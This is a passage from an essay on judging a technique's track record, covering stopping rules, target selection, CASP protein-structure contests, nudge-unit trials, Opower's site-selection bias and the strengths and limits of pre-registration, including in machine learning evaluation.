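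Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that a dated, public plan does not help readers judge the severity of a test on Karl Popper's account. Rubin says the same of Mayo's account if researchers may depart from the plan.

### The likelihood principle

Statisticians also disagree about whether a researcher's intentions matter. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable the observed data are under each one. Results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant, and therefore so is the stopping rule, which is the researchers' plan for when to stop collecting data.

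Two teams can get the same results while following different plans. One decides to try exactly ten targets, fails on the first nine and succeeds on the tenth. The other decides to keep going until it succeeds, and its first success also comes on the tenth target. The choice of plan doesn't change the probability of this sequence. With the success rates used earlier (60% for a good technique and 10% for a weak one), the likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.004 for both teams, and their records are equally strong evidence against the technique.

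Anyone who judges tests by their severity will object that the team that meant to continue until it succeeded was certain to succeed eventually, even with a weak technique, while the other team was not. Conventional significance tests treat such plans differently. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the plan was to toss it twelve times, a fair coin would produce at least nine heads 7.3% of the time. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would take at least twelve tosses 3.3% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the same twelve tosses are significant only under the second plan.

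The likelihood principle allows readers to discount a success because of how the team chose its target, even though it might seem to make the team's intentions irrelevant. When a team tries ten targets and publishes one success, its readers observe only the announcement. The probability of that announcement depends on the team's rule for making it, just as the probability of the host opening a particular door in the Monty Hall problem depends on his rule for choosing. If the team was always going to continue until it succeeded and then announce only that its technique had worked, the announcement was certain whether the technique was good or weak, so its ratio is 1 rather than the full 6.

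So the principle doesn't conflict with discounting selected targets, because the selection is part of the data. A stopping rule drops out of the calculation only if the reader can see all the results that the decision to stop depended on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* attributes a related view to Peter Achinstein, who thinks predictivism looks plausible partly because of the selection procedures that generate evidence.

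Maher describes a case in which selection reverses the value of a prediction. An experimenter secretly tosses a coin 100 times in advance. If the last toss was heads, the experimenter shows the subject the first 99 results, and if it was tails, the experimenter asks the subject to predict all 100. Suppose a subject who is asked to predict gets the first 99 right and predicts heads for the last. That prediction is certain to be wrong, so anyone who knew the experimenter's rule would bet on tails despite the subject's record.

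Some disagreement about stopping rules remains, but it is less worrying than it looks. Suppose a team reports every attempt and plans to continue until its complete record favours "good" over "weak" by 20 to 1. If the technique is weak, the chance of ever reaching that point is at most one in twenty. But this limit holds only if the team fixed both hypotheses beforehand. If the team can look at the results and then claim that its technique works on "targets like the third, the eighth and the ninth", it can always find a hypothesis that fits very well. Readers who accept the likelihood principle must then give the tailored hypothesis a low prior probability, and few of them will know how low it should be.

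### From theories to techniques

Syrjänen objects to coin examples mainly because the subject hides her method, whereas scientists publish their theories and evidence. Two researchers might both propose the theory that a certain geological event makes an earthquake more likely. One derives it from accepted geology and then finds that records from around the world agree. The other notices the pattern in those records and then finds that accepted geology explains it. Both end with the same simple theory and the same evidence, so Syrjänen sees no reason to trust the theory more in one case than in the other.

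This is persuasive about theories, but techniques are often more like the subject with the coin. A reader may have all the code of a forecasting program, or every number inside a language model, and still have to try it on the next target to find out how well it will do. Maher's argument also needs fewer steps for a technique. It treats a successful prediction as evidence that the scientist's method is reliable, and then treats that reliability as a reason to believe the theory. A technique needs only the first step, because its reliability is what we want to establish. Weak predictivism is therefore enough to make the history of a success matter, whether or not order counts in itself.

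But prediction alone doesn't make a track record trustworthy. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. The winner made a genuine prediction, but someone who hears only from the winner has almost no evidence that the winner can predict tosses. Syrjänen argues that science as a whole has the same problem, because so many theorists have competed for so long that some were bound to predict well by accident.

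John Worrall's account of prediction helps show what a success supports when developers have used the target to adjust their technique. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall asks whether scientists needed the evidence to fill in something that the theory left open. He argues that the time order of theory and evidence does not itself matter. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands then support the wave theory with that particular wavelength, but only for someone who already has other grounds for accepting the theory.

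When developers adjust a transcription program until it reads one archive's registers, their success shows which settings suit those registers. It is weaker evidence for the program's general approach, because other approaches might have done equally well with the same amount of adjustment.

### Flattering targets and tailored techniques

In 1982 Michael Gardner distinguished two ways in which evidence can be new to a theory. It is problem-novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve, and use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Decades before general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Elie Zahar held that Einstein did not use this shift to construct his theory. If so, the shift was use-novel, even if Einstein hoped to explain it.

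The same distinction applies to targets. A target is problem-novel for a technique if the developers were not working on that problem when they made the technique, and use-novel if they did not use results on the target to shape the technique. A target can have one kind of novelty without the other, and the order in which a team works affects which kind is likely to be lost.

A team that works problem-first commits to a target and then looks for something that will solve it. It deliberately gives up problem-novelty, and if it sticks to the target and reports the outcome, it can't switch to a more flattering target. But it can easily lose use-novelty by adjusting the technique until it works on that target. Suppose the target is a set of twenty yes-or-no questions and the team tries worthless variants of a program, each of which guesses at random. A single variant has about a 0.6% chance of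 getting at least sixteen answers right. With a hundred variants, there is a 45% chance that at least one does so, and with a thousand it is nearly certain. On twenty new questions, the winning variant would average ten correct answers.

Technique-first work has the opposite weakness. If a team finishes its technique before it meets the target, it cannot have fitted the technique to that target, so the result is use-novel. But the owner of the technique usually picks the target. Owners who know their technique well can guess where it will do best, so they may not need to try several targets and hide the failures. Dellsén's worry about fraud also applies more strongly here, because once the technique is fixed, an owner can manipulate only the choice of target and the scoring.

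Problem-first work therefore needs a held-out target, which the developers don't see until they have finalised the technique. It should be of the same kind as the targets the claim covers. Technique-first work needs a target chosen by lot or by someone other than the technique's owner. If neither is possible, it needs a full count of the targets tried. One safeguard can't replace the other, because an owner can choose a held-out target that happens to suit the technique, and an outsider can set a fair target that the developers then spend a year fitting the technique to. The First Proof organisers guarded against both problems by choosing the questions themselves and withholding their own proofs.

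Neither safeguard is necessary if the claim is only about the target. An archive that wants its own registers transcribed has no reason to mind if the developers designed the program around them, as long as someone checks the transcripts. The history of the choice starts to matter when the developers offer the program to another archive.

Syrjänen doubts that holding data back is worthwhile. A larger sample itself protects against overfitting, and modellers can also use cross-validation, in which they split a dataset into parts, fit the model to all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. One researcher might fit a model to 200 observations and successfully predict another 200, while a second fits a model to all 400 with cross-validation. If the two models are about equally simple, Syrjänen sees no compelling reason to prefer the first and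 thinks the second may well be better.

That is good advice for someone who wants the best model, but someone who needs to know how well a model will work in a new place may still have to hold back some data for testing. Syrjänen cites a study in which Liem and colleagues estimated people's ages from brain scans. Their model's error was around four years in cross-validation on the original dataset, but twice as large on a dataset from another country and a different scanner. The model improved when the researchers also trained it on part of the new dataset, which Syrjänen takes as an argument for fitting models to more data. But the researchers discovered the larger error only because they had first tested the model on scans they had not used to build it. To find out how well the improved model works in a third country, they would need scans from there too.

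## What changes when someone outside the project sets the problem?

When someone outside the project sets the problem, the developers can't pick a target that makes their technique look good. If the outsider needs the problem solved, a success also directly supports the claim that the technique helps with a problem someone has. The outsider may judge the result too, in which case the developers don't score their own work.

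An archive provides all three benefits if it needs a damaged register transcribed, chooses the register itself and has its own archivist check the transcript. Many arrangements provide only one or two. The First Proof mathematicians chose the questions and could check the answers, but they didn't need the proofs because they already had them. In hidden-objective audits, one team trains a secret goal into an AI model and challenges another team to find it. The first team doesn't need the answer either, because it already knows the goal. A customer with an urgent problem may need an answer but be unable to check it.

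### Predicting protein structures blind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can easily find the order of the amino acids, but determining the shape takes slow laboratory work with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests programs that try to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids.

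*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not made public. The organisers send the sequences to the entrants, who usually have three weeks to return their models, while fully automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory's structure. Entrants can't fit their programs to the answer, because nobody outside the laboratory has seen it, and sometimes the laboratory hasn't solved it yet.

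In the 2020 round, 97 research groups tested 215 methods. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the backbone of a model follows that of the experimental structure. Above 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 90 the model is roughly as accurate as the experiment. AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. Assessors divide proteins into parts called domains and score each one separately. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains, counting the best of the five models each group could submit. In the assessors' overall ranking, it had 244.0 points and the next group had 90.8. Other groups produced a better model for only four targets.

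Readers usually have to guess how often weaker techniques would have succeeded on the same targets. CASP provides an estimate, because many groups attempt the same targets in the same weeks. Earlier rounds help too. On the hardest proteins, the best models scored a little over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. Luck could explain why one of 215 methods came first, but not why one group had so large a lead across so many proteins.

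DeepMind was still developing AlphaFold 2 when the contest began. It entered the system in the category that allows human help, and a researcher checked the predictions before submitting them. The team intervened by hand on a few targets. It also changed the system during the contest, after a protein of 2,180 amino acids exposed a weakness with long chains, and used the new version on later targets. None of this gave the team access to the answers, so the targets were still use-novel. But the scores reflect the work of the staff as well as the system, and they come from more than one version of it. Jumper and colleagues report that the final version does equally well without intervention.

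CASP's targets and judging are independent, but most of the laboratories were going to get their structures anyway, so they had little need for predictions. There were exceptions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention that AlphaFold 2's models could help solve crystal structures that had given experimenters trouble. In the same year, the CASP community also modelled ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19. Those structures were urgently needed, but nobody knew them, so assessors had nothing to compare the models with.

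Even an independently determined structure can be wrong. For one of the 2020 targets, the best models fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. The hardest targets also tended to have the poorest laboratory data, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't tell whether the slightly lower scores on those targets came from errors in the predictions or in the measurements.

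A protein can become a CASP target only if some laboratory wants its structure and can determine it in time, so the targets are not a random sample of proteins. If proteins that resist laboratory methods are also harder to predict, CASP scores will overstate how well a program would do on them, and these are the proteins for which biologists most need predictions.

### How CASP chose its later targets

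The 2022 and 2024 rounds added RNA, proteins bound to small molecules, and molecules that switch between several shapes. For the 2024 round, 56 laboratory groups supplied 101 targets, and two drug companies provided sets of proteins bound to candidate drugs. By then, predictions for single proteins had little room for improvement. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one entrant had predicted the correct fold for every one.

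AlphaFold 2's success on single proteins in 2020 was a poor guide to how well neural networks would do in the other categories. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rated more than 30% of the targets made of several proteins as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that neural networks did no better than older methods on RNA, and that both did badly unless scientists already knew the structure of a related molecule. They suggest that the main reason is a shortage of known RNA structures to train on.

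In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3, the successor system, struggles to predict and that would have practical value if solved, such as antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise. This is a sensible way to direct effort, and it makes the targets more useful than before. But the results will understate how well AlphaFold 3 does on ordinary proteins. They may also make rival systems look better by comparison than they are, because the organisers sought out only AlphaFold 3's weaknesses. Assessors were still scoring the entries in November 2026.

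### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people free to decide. Academics and government teams known as nudge units have both tested many nudges. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared the two groups' randomised trials. They obtained the results of every trial that two American units had run since 2015, one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. They kept the trials that had a control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentive, and applied the same rules to published trials from two earlier reviews.

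| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The published nudges appeared to work about six times as well. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to selective publication. They found nine journal trials whose best result was just above the usual threshold of statistical significance, and only two just below it. They estimate from the whole pattern that trials with no significant results were a tenth as likely to be published as trials with at least one. Correcting for this reduces the journal average from 8.7 points to 3.9, which closes about two-thirds of the gap.

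Small samples made the problem worse. A trial with a few hundred people in each group reaches significance only if the measured effect is large, so the small trials that get published tend to be those that overestimated the effect. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would happen if the nudge units had used the journals' sample sizes and the same selective publication. The average effect of the same nudges rose from 1.4 percentage points to about 3.4.

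In a fuller model, selective publication explains 77% of the gap, and differences in the kinds of nudge explain about 20%. For example, 28% of the journal nudges were in person, compared with under 1% of the units' nudges, and in-person nudges had larger effects. These shares are rough. The 77% has a standard error of 19 percentage points, and an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), concluded that selective publication could account for the entire gap.

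Most of the sixfold difference comes from which results reached the public, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of letting governments set the problems. The academics could have removed that part of the difference by publishing everything, without changing their targets. The remaining fifth or so combines the effects of the policy area, which a government might well dictate, with those of the method of contact and other features of the nudge. DellaVigna and Linos also didn't sort the journal trials by who had asked for them, and some may have been run in response to a real request.

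Outside demand only partly drove the units' trials, too. Their leaders said that whether they ran a trial depended mostly on having the data, enough people and the money. The units also evaluated their own nudges, without an outside judge, although they recorded every protocol and result. DellaVigna and Linos note that nobody has studied which government departments choose to work with nudge units, or why.

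The comparison shows that experts correct poorly for selection. Before seeing the results, the median academic in a survey predicted an effect of 4.0 points for the units' trials, almost three times the true figure. The median nudge practitioner came closer, predicting 1.95, possibly because practitioners had seen more of the trials that failed.

### Eager customers

Complete reporting doesn't help if the people who ask for a technique are unusually well suited to it. Opower ran a scheme in which utilities mailed households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households and 58 utilities. He had results from every trial that began before February 2013, so selective publication can't explain what he found.

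Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average reduction in electricity use at the next 101 sites. The actual average was 1.26%. The predictions from his two methods were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, overstating the reduction by about a third and a half respectively. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

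The early trials measured their own effects correctly but overpredicted the savings at later sites, because the early sites were different. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, starting with personal contacts and companies they thought would be interested. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were keener to join, and their customers also responded more strongly to the reports. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the scheme worked, and then got smaller savings. Many utilities also began with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut, and extended the scheme to others later.

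Opower would work with any utility that was willing to pay, so its own choice of targets played a fairly small part. Many utilities deliberately started with their heavy users, but the differences between early and late utilities seem to have been largely unplanned. Allcott reports that at the start neither Opower nor the utilities had much idea whether the scheme would work at scale, let alone which utilities would save the most. A technique can therefore end up being tested where it works unusually well without anyone intending it, because the same local conditions make people want it and make it work.

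Statistical adjustment didn't solve the problem. Allcott corrected for differences between households, such as income, house size and electric heating, but the correction for electric heating made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites, and the later sites had more such homes, so the method predicted larger savings there, but the actual savings were smaller. Characteristics of the utilities and their regions helped more but explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

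In a trial before Opower's programmes, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

Medical trials have a similar problem when they include only skilled hospitals. Allcott describes two trials in the 1990s of an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better on drugs.

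People who want a technique applied can also bring problems on which it will do unusually badly. Allcott points out that an organisation keen to try new schemes may already run several good ones, which leaves less for the next to improve. Mathematicians list a problem as open because nobody has solved it, so a solver that works through these problems will fail more often than it would on the questions that come up in ordinary research. To tell whether the success rate is too high or too low, a reader therefore needs to know why the outsider came forward, as well as that an outsider chose the target.

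### The solver's choice and the sponsor's interest

Developers who don't set the problems can often still choose which ones to answer. A long list of other people's problems, such as the 700 Erdős problems that Aletheia attempted, leaves them as free to select as a list of their own. A company that receives requests from fifty archives and accepts the five with the cleanest registers has the same freedom.

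CASP limits entrants' freedom to choose their targets by giving them all the same list and a deadline, but it doesn't remove that freedom. In *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) evaluated every group that had submitted models for at least ten targets, so a group could skip most of the list and still qualify. But the omissions are public, whereas when a company turns down a customer, usually only the two of them know.

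The outsider may also want the technique to succeed. A manager who has paid for a scheme would rather report that it worked, and a charity may lose its funding if a trial goes badly. Allcott cites Lant Pritchett's argument that such incentives can bias which programmes get evaluated, since organisations are more willing to allow independent trials of programmes they already know are effective. Opower's pay under its first ten contracts didn't depend on results, but good results helped it win later customers. Opower's own analysts also calculated the savings for the 111 trials, using methods and code they had agreed with Allcott.

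A judge who wants good news can do as much damage as a selective developer. Take again a good technique that succeeds on 60% of targets and a weak one that succeeds on 10%, and suppose that the customer judging the results wrongly accepts three in ten failures. The good technique then gets a favourable verdict 72% of the time and the weak one 37% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict is 0.72/0.37, or about 1.9, compared with 6 for an accurate judge. The customer's need for a solution doesn't prevent these errors and may make them worse.

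Judges can have ties to the contestants as well. CASP (2026) lists John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker, who leads a competing research group, on its scientific advisory board. In a forum post, boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. These ties are less worrying because the assessors score the models against laboratory structures rather than relying on general impressions, and they can't enter the parts of the contest they judge. Slides by Kryshtafovych for the 2024 round also describe a blind assessment, followed by an "open cards" meeting for the assessors. A contestant with influence over the contest would probably find it easier to affect which categories the organisers include than how the assessors score a particular model.

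### When outside demand adds weight

A success on an outsider's problem deserves extra weight if the outsider picked the problem for reasons unrelated to how well the technique would do on it. A laboratory that offers CASP whatever protein it is working on nearly meets this condition. A utility that joins an energy-saving trial because its customers care about saving energy does not meet it, although its result may be a good guide for other utilities with similar customers.

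The developers must also be unable to drop the problem quietly if they fail. To rule this out, they can accept every problem on a list, or publish how many they attempted and how many they turned down. Whoever judges the result must be able to recognise a failure and have no reason to hide it. The most convincing judge is often someone who will use the answer and suffer if it is wrong, such as a crystallographer who needs a model good enough to make sense of the X-ray data. A customer who only has to report to a superior that the project went well is much less convincing.

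Someone's need for a solution adds little to the likelihood ratio. It mainly makes the success relevant, because solving a problem that someone has is valuable even if the technique never works again. Showing that a technique works on most problems of a kind still requires random sampling. Allcott used results from all 111 Opower trials to test how much random sampling would have helped. The average from randomly selected sites was a better guide to the overall average than the average from the earliest sites, and the difference remained large until all but the last ten to thirty sites were included.

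Random selection is hard to arrange when the outsiders can refuse. Evaluators of job-training programmes set up under a 1982 American law had hoped to choose their sites at random. They approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed to take part.

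## What does pre-registration fix, and what does it leave open?

Researchers who set their own problem can still commit to a plan in advance by pre-registering it with a service that dates it. A good plan for a psychology experiment states the hypothesis, the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical test. Readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

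A Registered Report adds a commitment from a journal. The researchers submit their introduction and methods before they collect data, and reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. If the journal accepts the proposal, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Nature Communications started considering such proposals in 2020, in psychology, epidemiology and a few related areas, and announced in *Expanding registered reports* (2022) that it was opening the format to every field.

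The two arrangements limit different freedoms:

| What researchers might do | Pre-registration | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to an outcome that came out better | Readers can see the switch | Reviewers also check for it |
| Switch to an analysis that came out better | Readers can see it if the plan was specific | Reviewers can demand a specific plan |
| Present a surprise as something they had predicted | Readers can see that the plan doesn't mention it | Reviewers also check for it |
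| Leave a failed study unpublished | Readers can find the plan if it is public | The journal has agreed to publish, though the researchers can withdraw |
| Choose a target that suits the technique | No protection | Reviewers may object |

A loose plan leaves researchers much of this freedom. *Two Pitfalls of Preregistration*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles site, criticises the plan for a study of ego depletion, the idea that people run short of self-control after using it. The researchers registered eight predictions with three measures of performance for each, making 24 tests, and didn't say which test was the main one. A single significant result with a p-value of 0.028 would then be unimpressive, because if the tests were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 1 − 0.972²⁴, or about 49%.

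Another loophole is that some services let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A team could privately register ten plans, each for a different target, and release only the one that succeeded. Readers would then think the result had a likelihood ratio of 6 when the actual ratio was 1.5.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publication, and all of the later ones had.

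Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If none of those twelve was among the two that succeeded on their main outcome, teams free to report any measure as the main outcome could have claimed success in 14 of the 25 trials. That is 56%, almost exactly the rate in the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift to comparing new drugs with effective treatments, which would make a benefit harder to show, probably doesn't explain it. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but their influence should have increased the number of positive results. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less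 for a new treatment to add, and the Institute had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline.

Their list of trials suggests that the decline may also be partly due to harder targets. Many early trials measured something easier to change than survival, such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery. By a rough classification, 10 of the 17 early successes were of this kind, while only 4 of the 25 later trials had such a measure as their main outcome. Harder targets can't explain the whole decline, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

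The dates also complicate any simple account of registration's effect. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so those teams can't have registered before they began. Kaplan and Irvin required only that a team had registered before publication. That requirement would discourage teams from switching outcomes late, but it doesn't show that they chose the outcome before anyone saw data.

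### Registered Reports in psychology

The contrast in psychology is about as large. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Suppose psychologists' hypotheses really succeed 44% of the time and selective publication explains the entire gap. If every success was published, only about one failure in thirty was. Flexible analysis turns some failures into successes before any editor sees them, so a smaller share of the remaining failures would have to go unpublished to produce the same gap.

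But the hypotheses in Registered Reports may also have differed from those in standard papers. A psychologist who suspects that a famous effect isn't real has a good reason to choose a Registered Report, since the journal will publish a negative result. Riskier hypotheses would lower the success rate even if researchers were no more honest. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives a plausible factor, and a comparison of this kind can't support a much stronger conclusion.

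The evidence for pre-registration is more mixed when no journal has promised to publish the results. *A survey of researchers’ attitudes to preregistration in animal research* cites work in which pre-registered studies reported fewer significant results and smaller effects, but adds that robust evidence is still scarce. Psychologists who matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, excluding Registered Reports, found almost the same rates of positive results, 69% and 68%. They counted every hypothesis they could find, not only the first, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Scheel and colleagues. Still, the similar rates make it doubtful that pre-registration has much effect by itself.

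### A perfect plan for a flattering target

Researchers usually choose the target before they write the plan, so even a perfect plan can't correct a bad choice. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) show how much the choice matters with an example from social media. Using the same posts and the same model, researchers can predict whether a post will be shared at least ten times with close to 100% accuracy, or predict how many times each post will be shared and explain only about 35% of the variation. The yes-or-no version looks much better because very few posts reach ten shares.

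Suppose a program checks posts for a property that 2% of them have. Its team publicly registers a single test on 10,000 new posts and defines success as at least 95% correct. The team runs the program once, gets 98% and reports the result, without changing or hiding anything. But a program that answers "no" to every post would also be right about 98% of the time. Good and worthless programs are both almost certain to pass, so the success has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely helps distinguish them.

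The team could register a stricter criterion, such as finding at least half of the posts that reach ten shares while raising few false alarms. A worthless program would then fail. But if the team draws all the posts from a few celebrities whose followers behave predictably, a success will be weak evidence that the program works on posts by anyone else. If it draws them at random from the whole site, the result will be representative but may still not help a health agency that needs to know which false rumours will spread.

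Pre-registration can keep the reported number of attempts accurate, but it doesn't make a target difficult, typical or important. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can pre-register a measure that is a poor stand-in for success in real use, or a test on an unrepresentative dataset. The reviewers of a Registered Report can object to an easy target, but the technique's developers will usually know better what makes it easy.

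### The case against pre-registration

Some critics think such problems make pre-registration irrelevant. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory it represents. If the match is poor, choosing the test in advance doesn't help. They also see little reason to expect pre-registration to lead researchers to better theories. The social media example supports their main point, because the team's test had almost nothing to do with skill at prediction.

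In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer and colleagues (2021) object on mathematical grounds that researchers can look at their data before choosing a test, as long as the calculation accounts for their having looked. Suppose researchers see which of two groups has the higher average, and only then test whether that group's average is really higher. The standard cut-off for a test in one direction, 1.645 standard errors, is meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gives one 10% of the time here because the researchers used the data to choose the direction. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5% without pre-registration. A pre-registered plan can even do harm, by committing researchers to a method whose assumptions turn out to be false while giving it "a superficial veneer of rigor".

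This is correct, and the same holds for targets. A reader can use 1.5 instead of 6, but only if they know that the team tried ten targets and announced just that it succeeded on at least one. Devezer and colleagues show that a careful team can draw valid conclusions without registering. They don't show how outsiders could distinguish that team from one that made the same search and didn't disclose it. A public register is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

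Rubin's claim that a plan can't help readers judge severity in Popper's sense rests on Popper's own measure of it:

P(e | h and b) / P(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the moment. The ratio is large when the hypothesis makes probable something that would otherwise be surprising. Nothing in it refers to the researcher's motives or to earlier attempts. Popper relied on other scientists to deal with bias, by criticising a colleague's pet theory and trying to refute it. For a published theory this is a reasonable division of labour. It works less well for a technique, because rivals can't criticise the use of targets they have never heard about.

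Rubin's argument about departures from the plan is harder to answer. A test's error rate depends on what the researchers would do over many repetitions. Supporters of pre-registration say researchers may change the plan if the data turn out to be odd, but nobody knows how often they would do so, or what they would change. Rubin concludes that readers can judge the severity of such a test no better than that of an unregistered one. He is right that they can't calculate an exact error rate. But they can ask for the result of the original analysis and check whether the conclusion still holds, whereas readers of an unregistered study don't know which analysis to ask for.

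The best defence of pre-registration is more modest than its enthusiasts' claims. Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, says that the value of pre-registration depends on one's philosophy of science. For those who want claims to face severe tests, a plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, but doesn't make it severe. Deborah Mayo accepts this rationale in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), and points out that it also explains when a plan is unnecessary. Police who search a DNA database choose their suspect after seeing the data. But if a false match has a one in a billion chance and the database holds a million profiles, the whole search has only about a 0.1% chance of turning up an innocent person. A search through ten targets with a weak technique is far more likely to mislead, so readers need to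 know about it.

### Cheap reruns in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have tried pre-registration only on a small scale. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. The 2020 proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that because the field rewards researchers for beating the best previous score, they tend to leave out negative results, and other groups waste time reproducing them. *The pre-registration workshop* explained that in 2021 authors submitted papers without results, and reviewers assessed the argument and the experimental design. The authors ran their experiments after acceptance, so these papers were Registered Reports.

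Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. It fits the usual routine in machine learning, where researchers train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on another, and test the final version on a third, which they are supposed to use only once. Before any training, they register the question, the outcome to predict, how they will split the data, how they will measure success and which simpler methods they will compare with the model. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they register its details, any changes to the plan and whether they have already seen the test data.

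Six doctoral students tried pre-registration in 90-minute sessions, using a survey of American teenagers to predict depression. The survey offered twelve possible measures of depression, and several students had to be reminded to commit to one before they started training. The researchers then asked what the students would do if the model scored worse on the test than they had expected. Three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again, although they had just used a procedure designed to prevent this. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but their answers suggest that people can fill in the form without understanding its purpose.

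Evaluators of AI systems have begun to adopt similar procedures. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, has evaluators register a plan and explain any departures from it in the final report. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, an initiative to build agreement about how to evaluate AI, as functionally a pre-registered protocol.

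Experiments run before registration are a much bigger problem for these procedures in machine learning than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on thousands of patients before deciding whether to register one. A machine learning team can often test its technique on a public dataset in an afternoon, so it could try ten datasets before writing its plan. The plan's date would show that it was written before the published run, but not that the published run was the first.

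Registering a rerun protects readers from flukes, but not from a team that already knows where its technique works. Suppose a team tries ten targets in private, picks one on which its technique worked, and registers a fresh run on that target. If the private success was luck, the fresh run is a fair test and a second success has the full ratio of 6. But if techniques perform consistently, a good one always works on the 60% of targets that suit it and a weak one on the 10% that suit it, so the fresh run will repeat the private result. A team with a weak technique will then get a registered success 65% of the time and a team with a good technique almost always, which brings the ratio back to 1.5.

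A held-out target prevents this if nobody on the team can try it before registering. When a study's results depend on a language model, researchers can adjust the set-up until the model gives them the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes using a model that hasn't been released yet as the held-out target. Researchers register the study and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In a pre-registered test of this proposal, six of the seven configurations that had produced a hacked result on an existing model failed to reproduce it on the new one.

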